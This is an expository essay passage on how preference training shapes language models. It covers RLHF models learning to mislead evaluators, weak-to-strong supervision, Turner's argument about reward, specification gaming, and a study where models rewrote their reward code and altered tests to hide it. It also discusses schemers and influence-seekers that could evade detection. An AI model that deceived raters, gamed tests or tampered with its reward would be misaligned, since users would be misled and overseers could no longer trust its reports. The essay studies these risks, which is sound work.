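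Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators approved fewer than half of the wrong answers about passages before RLHF and about two thirds afterwards. They used the full three minutes per question both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the change. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, the programming model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

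Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness as a check. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The cause of the flaws in the question-answering reward is seriously disputed. For their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that neither reward model received the passage and that the policy received only its opening. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as having become unanswerable. When they ran the original code, each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the policy lacks the text it needs, it can only guess, and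 a reward model without the passage can reward only how convincing that guess sounds.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They had enough computing power to test only this one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. When they had run the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but hid the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. So the change of model or prompting must have mattered too, and their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result is too strong.

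Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second argument has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But it does not explain why the policy should also be unable to read the passage. The original paper had also presented its method as standard RLHF without mentioning either restriction.

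This criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect.

The claim that training rewards predicting the rater holds only conditionally. When the reward model and the policy both had access to the relevant facts, the policy raised its score by being right, but when neither had access, the policy could learn little except how to sound right. This does not distinguish pleasing raters from pleasing users, because a user with three minutes to spare would have approved of the same wrong answers.

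Developers could try to reduce the problem by using better raters. In *Appendices*, a supplement to the 2022 essay on the site Cold Takes, Cotra considers having better-informed people score a model's conversations with less-informed ones, in the hope that it would learn to be honest with everyone. Sixth-graders would judge what it tells third-graders, ninth-graders would judge what it tells sixth-graders, and so on. Cotra replies that the chain has to end with the best judges the company can hire, and that the model could behave as though those judges were always watching. If the medieval Catholic Church had trained the model, using only its brightest scholars as raters, the model would still have learned to tell them what they believed. A more varied group of raters would cancel out some biases, and Cotra accepts that uncertainty about who is judging might often make the model less manipulative.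 But almost everyone shares some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, so better raters would eliminate some of the 60 misleading pairs but not all of them.

### Learning the task or the annotator

A model can benefit from a rater's mistakes only if it can predict them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found that even a small language model, BERT from 2018, learns patterns characteristic of the people who produced its training data. The study used three sets of test questions written by crowd workers.

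When each question included an identifier for its writer, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set about whether one sentence follows from another. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance. BERT could also identify a question's writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, its scores for recognising the five most prolific writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

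This knowledge did not carry over to new writers. Geva and colleagues left five small groups of writers out of the OpenBookQA training data, one group at a time. Accuracy on each group's questions was lower than on a random sample of the same size, by up to 23 points. To check whether prolific writers' questions were simply harder, they moved between 10% and 30% of one such writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MNLI. MNLI has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, while OpenBookQA has about 5,500 by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them.

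But these workers wrote the examples, and a person's writing contains many more clues than a choice between two answers. Individual quirks also matter less in preference training, where no rater's name appears in the prompt. InstructGPT's reward models predicted new raters' choices almost as well as those of the raters they were trained on. To exploit raters' errors, a model needs to predict the mistakes that raters share and distinguish them from the truth. Geva and colleagues did not test whether models can make that distinction. Knowing how a worker tends to phrase correct answers helps a model get more answers right.

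Current models are better equipped than BERT to distinguish correct answers from the answers most people give, because their training data includes a great deal of text about what people get wrong. Someone can ask a model for both answers to a trick question. This doesn't show whether preference training draws on the model's knowledge of common mistakes.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

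The premise that training finds whatever scores higher faces its best evidence from the main experiments of Burns and colleagues. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and studied a stand-in in which a small model supervises a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They compared it with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct labels:

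$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it, even though it would fit its training labels better than any other student.

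Nearly all the students outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered half of the gap. Adding a training term that made the student favor its own confident predictions over the labels raised the figure to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model had already learned much of the task in pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

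But the students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the labels. Stopping at peak accuracy would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues also note that a student simply fitted to unlimited data should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. The students' success therefore depended partly on training ending early.

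Students did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to preference training, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. More training on the text of the answers, without the raters' verdicts, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The correct labels in this experiment were the choices of people who had rated answers for ChatGPT, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have been an excellent predictor of raters' choices, whether or not those choices were best for users. Burns and colleagues also did not train a policy against any of these reward models, the step at which small errors can grow.

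Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This finding clearly counts against the argument, but Burns and colleagues caution that it may not hold for human supervisors. Their large models had no training in imitating small models, whereas language models imitate people throughout pretraining, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to reproduce.

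Theoretical work since then has mostly clarified when a student escapes its supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its model of the problem, training on biased labels does not generally converge on the true answer. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple kind of student. Write the supervisor's labels as $f + e$, where $f$ is the truth and $e$ is the error. Let $P$ pick out the part of a function that the student is able to represent, and $Q$ the rest. Then

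$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student's error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2$$

The student inherits the mistakes it can represent, $Pe$, and filters out those it can't, $Qe$. It also misses the part of the truth it can't represent, $Qf$. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also prove that a developer cannot always tell which case applies from unlabelled data, even an unlimited amount, and may need some correct labels to find out.

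Their result covers linear students trained to minimise squared error, which language models are not. It still explains how a rater's accuracy can be a poor guide to what a model learns from that rater. It also gives a reason to doubt that greater ability alone solves the problem, since a student that can represent more of the truth may also be able to represent more of the rater's mistakes.

In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on the same gap, using a chat dataset and two small open Qwen models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97% after five more days. The results then vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic reported that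 the agents had also gamed the measure in ways it had not anticipated, and it still describes a general solution as yet to be found. The agents could send their attempts to a server that scored them, but developers have no such server for questions their raters cannot judge, the questions that matter most to the argument.

### Whether honest work is easier to learn

Comparing scores leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. A model that deceives a rater has to keep track of both what is true and what the rater will believe, while an honest model only has to track what is true. If the two earn nearly the same reward, as with 950 wins and 970, training may settle on honesty because it is simpler. Cotra accepts in the appendices that this could happen, but expects a much wider gap in reward because people have large blind spots. Cotra adds that humans may find lying difficult for evolutionary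 reasons that need not apply to a model.

Honesty may not be simpler in any case. In the diamond vault example, the direct translator has to convert the AI's concepts into human ones, which takes more work the stranger those concepts are. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers depend heavily on the AI's internal state, because a simulator was expected to ignore it. The Center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would vary with the AI's state but report nothing the AI knew. The counterexample is hypothetical, but it shows that simplicity does not automatically favour the truth.

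The case for honesty is stronger when the task is easy to check. If a model is asked to sort a list of names, sorting it is usually the simplest way to satisfy the rater, who can quickly see whether the list is in order. But when the task is to review eighty scientific papers, reading them all carefully takes far more work than producing a fluent summary, and a rater with ten minutes may not be able to tell the difference. As tasks become harder to check, doing the work takes more effort relative to appearing to do it, and raters make more mistakes that a model can learn to predict. So even if honest work is easier to learn on simple tasks, that advantage should shrink on difficult ones.

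Nobody has measured how fast it shrinks, and experiments with small supervisors gave mixed results. When Burns and colleagues made the student larger relative to its supervisor, the student recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles.

Cotra has described the evidence that would count most against the argument. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red objects, and set up training that rewards using it. They would then correctly predict, repeatedly and in many domains, that the model will do something else instead, such as approaching purple objects. The finding that large students copied fewer mistakes comes fairly close, since their training rewarded copying. But Burns and colleagues had not predicted that result, and they were unsure whether the mistakes were easy for the students to represent.

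## Whether a trained model aims at reward

A model can win more comparisons by predicting what its raters will prefer, without aiming for a high score. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce models with that aim. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and Turner thought many researchers had mistaken this for a description of the trained model. Turner argues that reward changes the model during training, and that the trained model may pursue something quite different.

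### Where the reward enters

Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the proximal policy optimisation behind InstructGPT. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives its objective for a language model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

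Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer that the policy writes, and $R(x,y)$ is its reward. For a single prompt, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all possible answers. Changing the weights changes the probabilities in this sum but not the rewards. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest is

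$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can add up every possible answer, so the training program samples one and takes a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient here points towards weights that make the sampled answer more likely. The reward multiplies the step, just as the learning rate $\alpha$ does. Suppose a model gives one of two answers and chooses the first with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a single weight that starts at 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a reward of 1, one sample of the first answer raises $z$ to 0.05 and the answer's probability from 50% to 51.2%. A reward of 2 would double the step, and a reward of −1 would reverse it.

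The network's input is the prompt and the tokens written so far, not the reward. The training program computes the reward once the answer is complete and uses it to adjust the weights, so the model doesn't receive reward the way a worker receives wages. Practical methods usually subtract an average score from the reward first, which makes below-average answers less likely, but the result still only sets the size and direction of the weight adjustment.

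The textbook description is partly right. The same equations show that, averaged over many samples, the steps move the weights towards higher expected reward. Training therefore maximises reward, at least approximately, but this does not establish what the resulting network is trying to do, if anything.

A short calculation shows which traits the steps strengthen. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers open with a compliment, those answers score $a$ on average, and the rest score $b$. If $p = \sigma(z)$ and nothing else changes, then

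$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[\,p\,a + (1-p)\,b\,\big] = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Training makes compliments more common whenever complimentary answers score higher on average, and the model need not represent why they do. Training also makes reasoning about what the grader wants more common if answers reached that way score higher, but very slowly while such reasoning is rare, and not at all if it never appears. For the same advantage in score, the training gradient toward it is about 250 times smaller when it appears in one answer in a thousand than when it appears in half of them.

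In a real network, strengthening one trait can strengthen or weaken others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use these measurements to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are now mostly qualitative.

### Turner's pizza

The essay's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and routines that led up to it, such as looking forward to seeing friends and lifting a slice to the mouth. None of these thoughts was about reward, so the person becomes keener on friends and pizza, not on reward. If the person had been thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, the brain would have strengthened that thought instead,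 and they would gradually come to act more for the sake of reward.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, the agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat it and get no reward. This definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking, by contrast, requires the agent to have beliefs about a grader. In preference training, the corresponding choice is between an answer that wins the rater's vote but is useless to the user and one that helps the user but loses the vote.

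Turner now divides the essay into three claims. One is that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes the trained agent a reward optimizer, which follows from the update rule and is hard to dispute. Another is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. When a developer rewards a robot for picking up trash, the reward strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash, and Turner thinks it is a mistake to treat the reward as a measure of how good a tidy room is. This claim applies less neatly to preference training, because developers fit a reward model to raters' choices and its scores do reflect which answers those raters consider better, although they don't show what the policy values.

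The remaining claim predicts that reinforcement learning will not in practice produce systems that primarily aim at reward. It could be false even if the other two are true, so it needs its own arguments. One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore select for agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet produced humans who want many things besides spreading their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. This happened in practice with the CoinRun agent that learned to run right.

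Turner also expected an agent to acquire some other aim first and then protect it. A robot that cares about tidying and understands its training would avoid pressing its own reward button, because it would know that this would teach it to press the button instead of tidying. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. Real AI systems leave many rewarding actions untried, just as many people never try cocaine.

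### When the task and the reward come apart

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano raised the objection that matters most for human raters. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. He thought limited exploration would preserve the aim of completing the task only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. He considered evolution weak evidence either way, since much besides a search for high reward shapes human brains.

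Lukas Finnveden traced the disagreement to how often reward and task diverge. Turner's view is plausible if they diverge only in a drastic case, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward, because the agent could come to value the task long before it met that case. It is less plausible if small discrepancies are common. Finnveden's example was RLHF, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human will reward most.

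"Almost always" is probably too strong. When a model chooses between two fixed answers, it gains nothing by predicting the rater's mistakes if the rater is usually right about that kind of question. But a model that writes its own answers can adjust the length, tone and confidence of each one, and each adjustment might please the rater without helping the user. Steven Byrnes added that regularisation, which many training methods use to keep a network's weights small or simple, could favour a policy that systematically scores slightly lower.

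### Systems that search for reward

Some systems do search for reward, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. The simplest exception among language models is best-of-$n$ sampling. The model writes, say, sixteen answers, and the user sees the one that a reward model scores highest, meaning the one it predicts raters would be most likely to choose. The whole system therefore searches for reward on every request, even if the network that writes the answers does not aim at reward.

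AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is harder to classify. It searches through possible moves and uses a learned network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner does not count it as aiming at reward, because the estimates guiding its search might track something else, such as capturing pieces. Critics reply that a longer search corrects those estimates, and that such programs sacrifice pieces when doing so makes a win more likely.

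A policy-gradient method can also produce a network that pursues reward after training ends. One example is a game with two levers, where only one pays out and the paying lever sometimes changes. A network that gets no information about payouts learns to pull the lever that used to pay and keeps pulling it after a change. A network with a memory and a record of its past payouts can learn to switch after a few failures, with no further change to its weights. For this second network, the payout is an input as well as a multiplier in training. Coding agents are in a similar position when they run tests and read how many failed. A chat model whose answer goes to a rater is not, because the rater chooses after the answer is finished.

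### Models that already know about reward

In the 2022 essay, Turner was thinking mainly of agents that begin reinforcement learning without any concept of reward. Such an agent would learn to care about trash or friends long before it could think about its own training, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on reinforcement learning textbooks, papers about RLHF and plenty of speculation about AI systems that cheat before developers start rewarding its answers. Turner mentioned that pretraining might change the argument but did not analyse how.

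In a later essay, Turner withdrew the argument from timing. If thoughts about reward are already present, the pizza example implies that reward can strengthen them like any other thoughts. *Demand Characteristics* (2026) describes how this could happen in a model with no bad intentions. The model works out what a training exercise is evaluating and scores well as a result, so training strengthens that way of thinking.

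Turner gave two further reasons why reward optimization now seems more likely than it did in 2022. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may then act it out because they classify themselves as clever AIs. Giving language models priorities has also proved easier than Turner expected, and a developer could presumably make reward one of them. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

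### Gaming a task and tampering with its score

Turner wrote the later essay because people kept asking whether the behaviour of recent models had refuted the first one. Models were often caught writing the expected outputs of unit tests directly into their code. Turner argues that "reward hacking", the usual name for this, covers two different things. Writing in the expected outputs is specification gaming. Reward optimization would mean trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the score. Turner considers nearly everything observed so far to be specification gaming.

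Specification gaming is common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every model gamed its task at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate. The newest models may be better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

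A model that cheats less may still be aiming for a high score, since a reward-seeker may write proper code when it expects the grader to catch a trick. A model can also cheat without reasoning about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a well-known agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of a reward model.

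A model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. Turner points out that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in the training text. It could also express a real desire for reward, as a means or as an end.

Turner relies on an experiment at Anthropic as evidence that models don't aim at reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, each requiring a bolder trick than the last. An early task rewarded the model for agreeing with the user's political views. A later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the final test, which was not part of training, the model could edit a mock-up of the code that computed its reward.

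After training on the full series of tasks, the model rewrote the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the reward code in 100,000 trials. Turner cites a lower count, 8 in about 33,000, but tampering was very rare by either count. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

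The low rate supports Turner less than it appears to. Denison and colleagues never rewarded tampering in training, so they measured how far gaming spreads to a new trick, not how often a model picks reward over the task when it clearly understands that it has to choose. The training series also raised the rate from zero to about one trial in 730. But the model had practised altering a checklist, so the 45 cases may reflect a habit of editing whatever file is used to judge its work. Turner acknowledges that tampering is only one form of reward optimization and that researchers have no reliable way to test for the others.

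Turner has specified what result would prove the prediction wrong. A published study would have to show that when a model can either get a higher reward signal or complete the task, but not both, it chooses the higher signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so. The model would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

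Turner made a second prediction about the cause. Even if such a model appeared, a critic would need further evidence that the cause was reinforcement learning and not stories about misbehaving AIs in the pretraining text. Repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI could provide that evidence.

These conditions are demanding. Knowingly deceiving a rater would seem to meet the requirement to act on the reward signal, but a model that cared only about raters' votes could stay honest for as long as honesty won them, and so never meet the conditions. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader can detect this milder kind of reward-seeking. Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning had increased it in one model, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

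### Motives that earn the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have tried to bring Turner's view and its rivals under one principle. In their behavioral selection model, training favours "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations that influence what a model does, to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes training to keep them. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. The main path through their causal graph runs as follows:

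$$\text{actions} \;\to\; \left\{\begin{array}{c}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reward-model score}\end{array}\right\} \;\to\; \text{reward} \;\to\; \text{influence in deployment} \;\to\; \text{long-term outcomes}$$

"Influence in deployment" is how much a pattern still shapes the model's behaviour once people are using it. To assess a motive, Mallen and Shlegeris find its goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal would increase this influence. Wanting to pass tests would, because passing tests causes reward. Wanting long-term power can too, because a model that training alters or discards will not gain that power.

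Whether a trained model aims at reward sometimes depends on what it can do. Suppose an agent aims to get a high number in the file where the developers log its rewards. If the only way to do that is to pass the tests, training will strengthen this aim. If the agent learns to edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, acting on the aim no longer increases that reward.

Three kinds of motive can in principle earn the maximum reward in this graph. They cannot be told apart by the model's behaviour during training, but they lead to different behaviour afterwards.

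| | Fitness-seekers | Schemers | Kludges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | Reward, or something close to it on the graph | A long-term outcome that influence would help bring about | Several narrower things that together earn full reward |
| Likely behaviour in deployment | Keep doing what a grader would score highly | Try to gain power | Depends on the mix, and may resemble training |
| Reason to expect them | One simple goal covers every task | A great many long-term goals would lead here | Quick, specialised responses need little reasoning |
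| Reason to doubt them | Developers can expose some of them with honest offers of reward for bad behaviour | They need extra reasoning that training never uses | They do worse on unfamiliar tasks |

Turner's pizza-eater is a kludge in this scheme, with separate drives for friends, food and routine. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) suggests that a kludge might include drives to hard-code test cases and to say sycophantic things to users. Whether a kludge survives depends partly on how varied the training is. Each time the model meets a new kind of task that none of its drives fit, but can tell what would score well, training strengthens the more general motive of scoring well. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow drive for each could be enough.

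When the grader is flawed, a model with the motives its developers intend does not receive the highest reward. A model that aims to write correct code, for example, loses points whenever a test requires an incorrect result. Developers can fix the test, or they can change the training instructions to ask for what the grader actually rewards. Under the second method, called inoculation prompting, a model told to pass the tests even where they are wrong is still following instructions when it does so.

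Many current models also finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. Mallen says the theory has a larger gap because it leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives. Mallen thinks this reflection might be the dominant influence.

### Varieties of reward-seeker

The classic fitness-seeker is the reward-on-the-episode seeker described in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*. An episode is roughly the period for which training holds a model accountable, so a model is not penalised for ignoring everything that happens later. In InstructGPT's training, an episode was a single answer. A model of this type would want that answer to score well and would not care whether the user later discovered that it had ruined their tax return. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*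 (2026) contrasts this type with a model that wants reward on a larger scale, such as reward for every model that shares its weights.

Carlsmith accepts that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce models that want reward, but thinks it natural to take the possibility seriously. Models that want reward do earn high reward, and developers can detect and penalise many other goals by creating situations in which pursuing them earns little reward. Curiosity, for example, would be easy to separate from reward in this way.

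"Reward" could also refer to several parts of the process. A model might want a rater to see something that looks good, want a high number from the reward model, or want training to reinforce its present behaviour. These outcomes normally coincide in training, but pursuing different ones could lead to different behaviour later. Carlsmith also distinguishes a model that wants to satisfy the graders of 2023 for ever from one that wants to satisfy whoever is grading now. If the developer replaced the raters, the first model would keep writing for the original ones, while the second would adapt to the new ones and have more reason to try to influence them.

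Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, argues that anyone who finds reward-on-the-episode seekers plausible should find some close relatives plausible too. One of them cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and three successive actions earn rewards of 2, 0 and 1. The episode's total is 3, but the returns are 3, 1 and 1, because the returns for the second and third actions exclude the 2 already earned. If the only reward comes at the end, as when a reward model scores a complete answer, every action has the same return and the two kinds of seeker behave alike.

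Another relative of the reward-seeker, the influence-seeker, wants to remain influential in deployment and will give up reward now to do so. It would therefore turn down the honest offers that expose reward-seekers. Mallen warns that developers who remove every reward-seeker they notice might be left with influence-seekers, which are harder to notice. An influence-seeker has a reason to please anyone whose opinion affects whether the developer keeps the model, including raters, testers and, if the company listens to them, users. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, but calls it "still somewhat incoherent". Its examples, such as hard-coding test cases and training on the test set, come mostly from tasks with automatic scores, not from conversations that people rated.

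### What a rater's vote strengthens

If Turner's prediction is right, it counts against only reward-seeking, one of the five things a model might have learned. It doesn't particularly support the hope that the model serves its users. When a rater picks an answer, training strengthens whatever produced it, which might have been an attempt to help, an expectation that the reader would approve, a drive to appear successful, or a habit of opening with a practised line.

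Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper in which someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. The model could cheerfully say yes, or it could say that it wants various things, that many of them would not help humans, and that it can't put all of its decision-making into words. A rater would probably prefer the cheerful reply even if the other were true. Training would then make the cheerful reply more likely, even if the model had never thought about its score, and users would hear it too.

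It is also unclear what a perfectly trained model would aim at when the reward is a person's approval. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger treats the approval itself as the natural target to consider. Carlsmith is inclined to say that the target is whatever people approve of, such as helpfulness and honesty, just as the target in a game that rewards gold coins is the coins. On Carlsmith's reading, a model that learned to be helpful would have learned what its training specified. But this is true only to the extent that raters approve of answers because they are helpful. If raters also approve of a confident tone, that tone is part of the target too.

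Training might change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that an agent penalised for refusing to hard-code an answer might conclude that its developers had wanted hard-coded answers. Similarly, a model whose raters liked flattery could come to believe, wrongly, that flattery helps people. It would flatter users just as a model that sought approval would, but unlike that model, it would have a reason to stop if it saw good evidence that flattery harms them.

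## The argument that training produces a generally helpful character

When a rater's vote strengthens whatever produced the winning answer, it may strengthen a whole character. Pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of people long before any rater sees its answers, and some of those people are helpful. Researchers who are hopeful about preference training tend to reason from this fact, roughly as follows:

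1. A pretrained model can already write as a great many characters, including patient, honest and knowledgeable ones.
2. Post-training, which means all training after pretraining, mostly selects one of these characters and refines it.
3. A character that wants to help is the simplest one that fits the ratings.
4. A character keeps its traits in new company, so this one will also help people, and cope with situations, that no rater saw.

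If this argument is right, the raters' main role was to select the model's character. The model would help users for the same reason it helped raters, as a conscientious doctor treats patients well whether or not an examiner is watching. InstructGPT's success with raters who had supplied none of its training data is consistent with this argument, but also with the rival explanations.

### An author and its characters

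Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author. In one example, a pretrained model continues a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To write a believable next line, the model has to represent what each character knows and wants. They treat the AI assistant as another character, the Assistant, whose lines are the replies users read. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The model could therefore produce a helpful character before anyone had rated its replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that post-training then revises how the model represents the Assistant's character.

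The Assistant also has traits that no developer would have picked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Both traits seem more likely to have come from human writing than from ratings.

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) gave a less comfortable version of the account. By one reader's summary of its core idea, the assistant character began as a very thin sketch, and models filled it in partly from what people write about language models. That writing includes a good deal of fiction and worry about machines that turn on their makers. Evan Hubinger agreed with almost all of the essay but doubted that talk of future alignment problems has much effect.

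Some evidence suggests that pretraining has at least some effect on the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. Its post-training probably never rewarded that goal, which is a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AIs behaving badly to one model's pretraining text and descriptions of AIs behaving well to another's. The first model's finished assistant behaved worse, and the second's behaved better.

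Measurements inside the networks support the claim that post-training mostly selects a character the model learned in pretraining. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a character resembles an AI assistant. Helpful human professionals fall close to the assistant end, and the same direction exists before post-training. Minder and colleagues found that less than 1% of features appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, because the features researchers can interpret may be disproportionately those inherited from pretraining. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could teach a model motives that belong to no character, although they saw no sign of this during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially.

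### Which character fits the ratings

To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that sort of character. In its strictest form, this is Bayes's rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the answer that training reinforces. $P(c)$ is the probability the model assigned to the character beforehand, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that the character would give that answer to the prompt.

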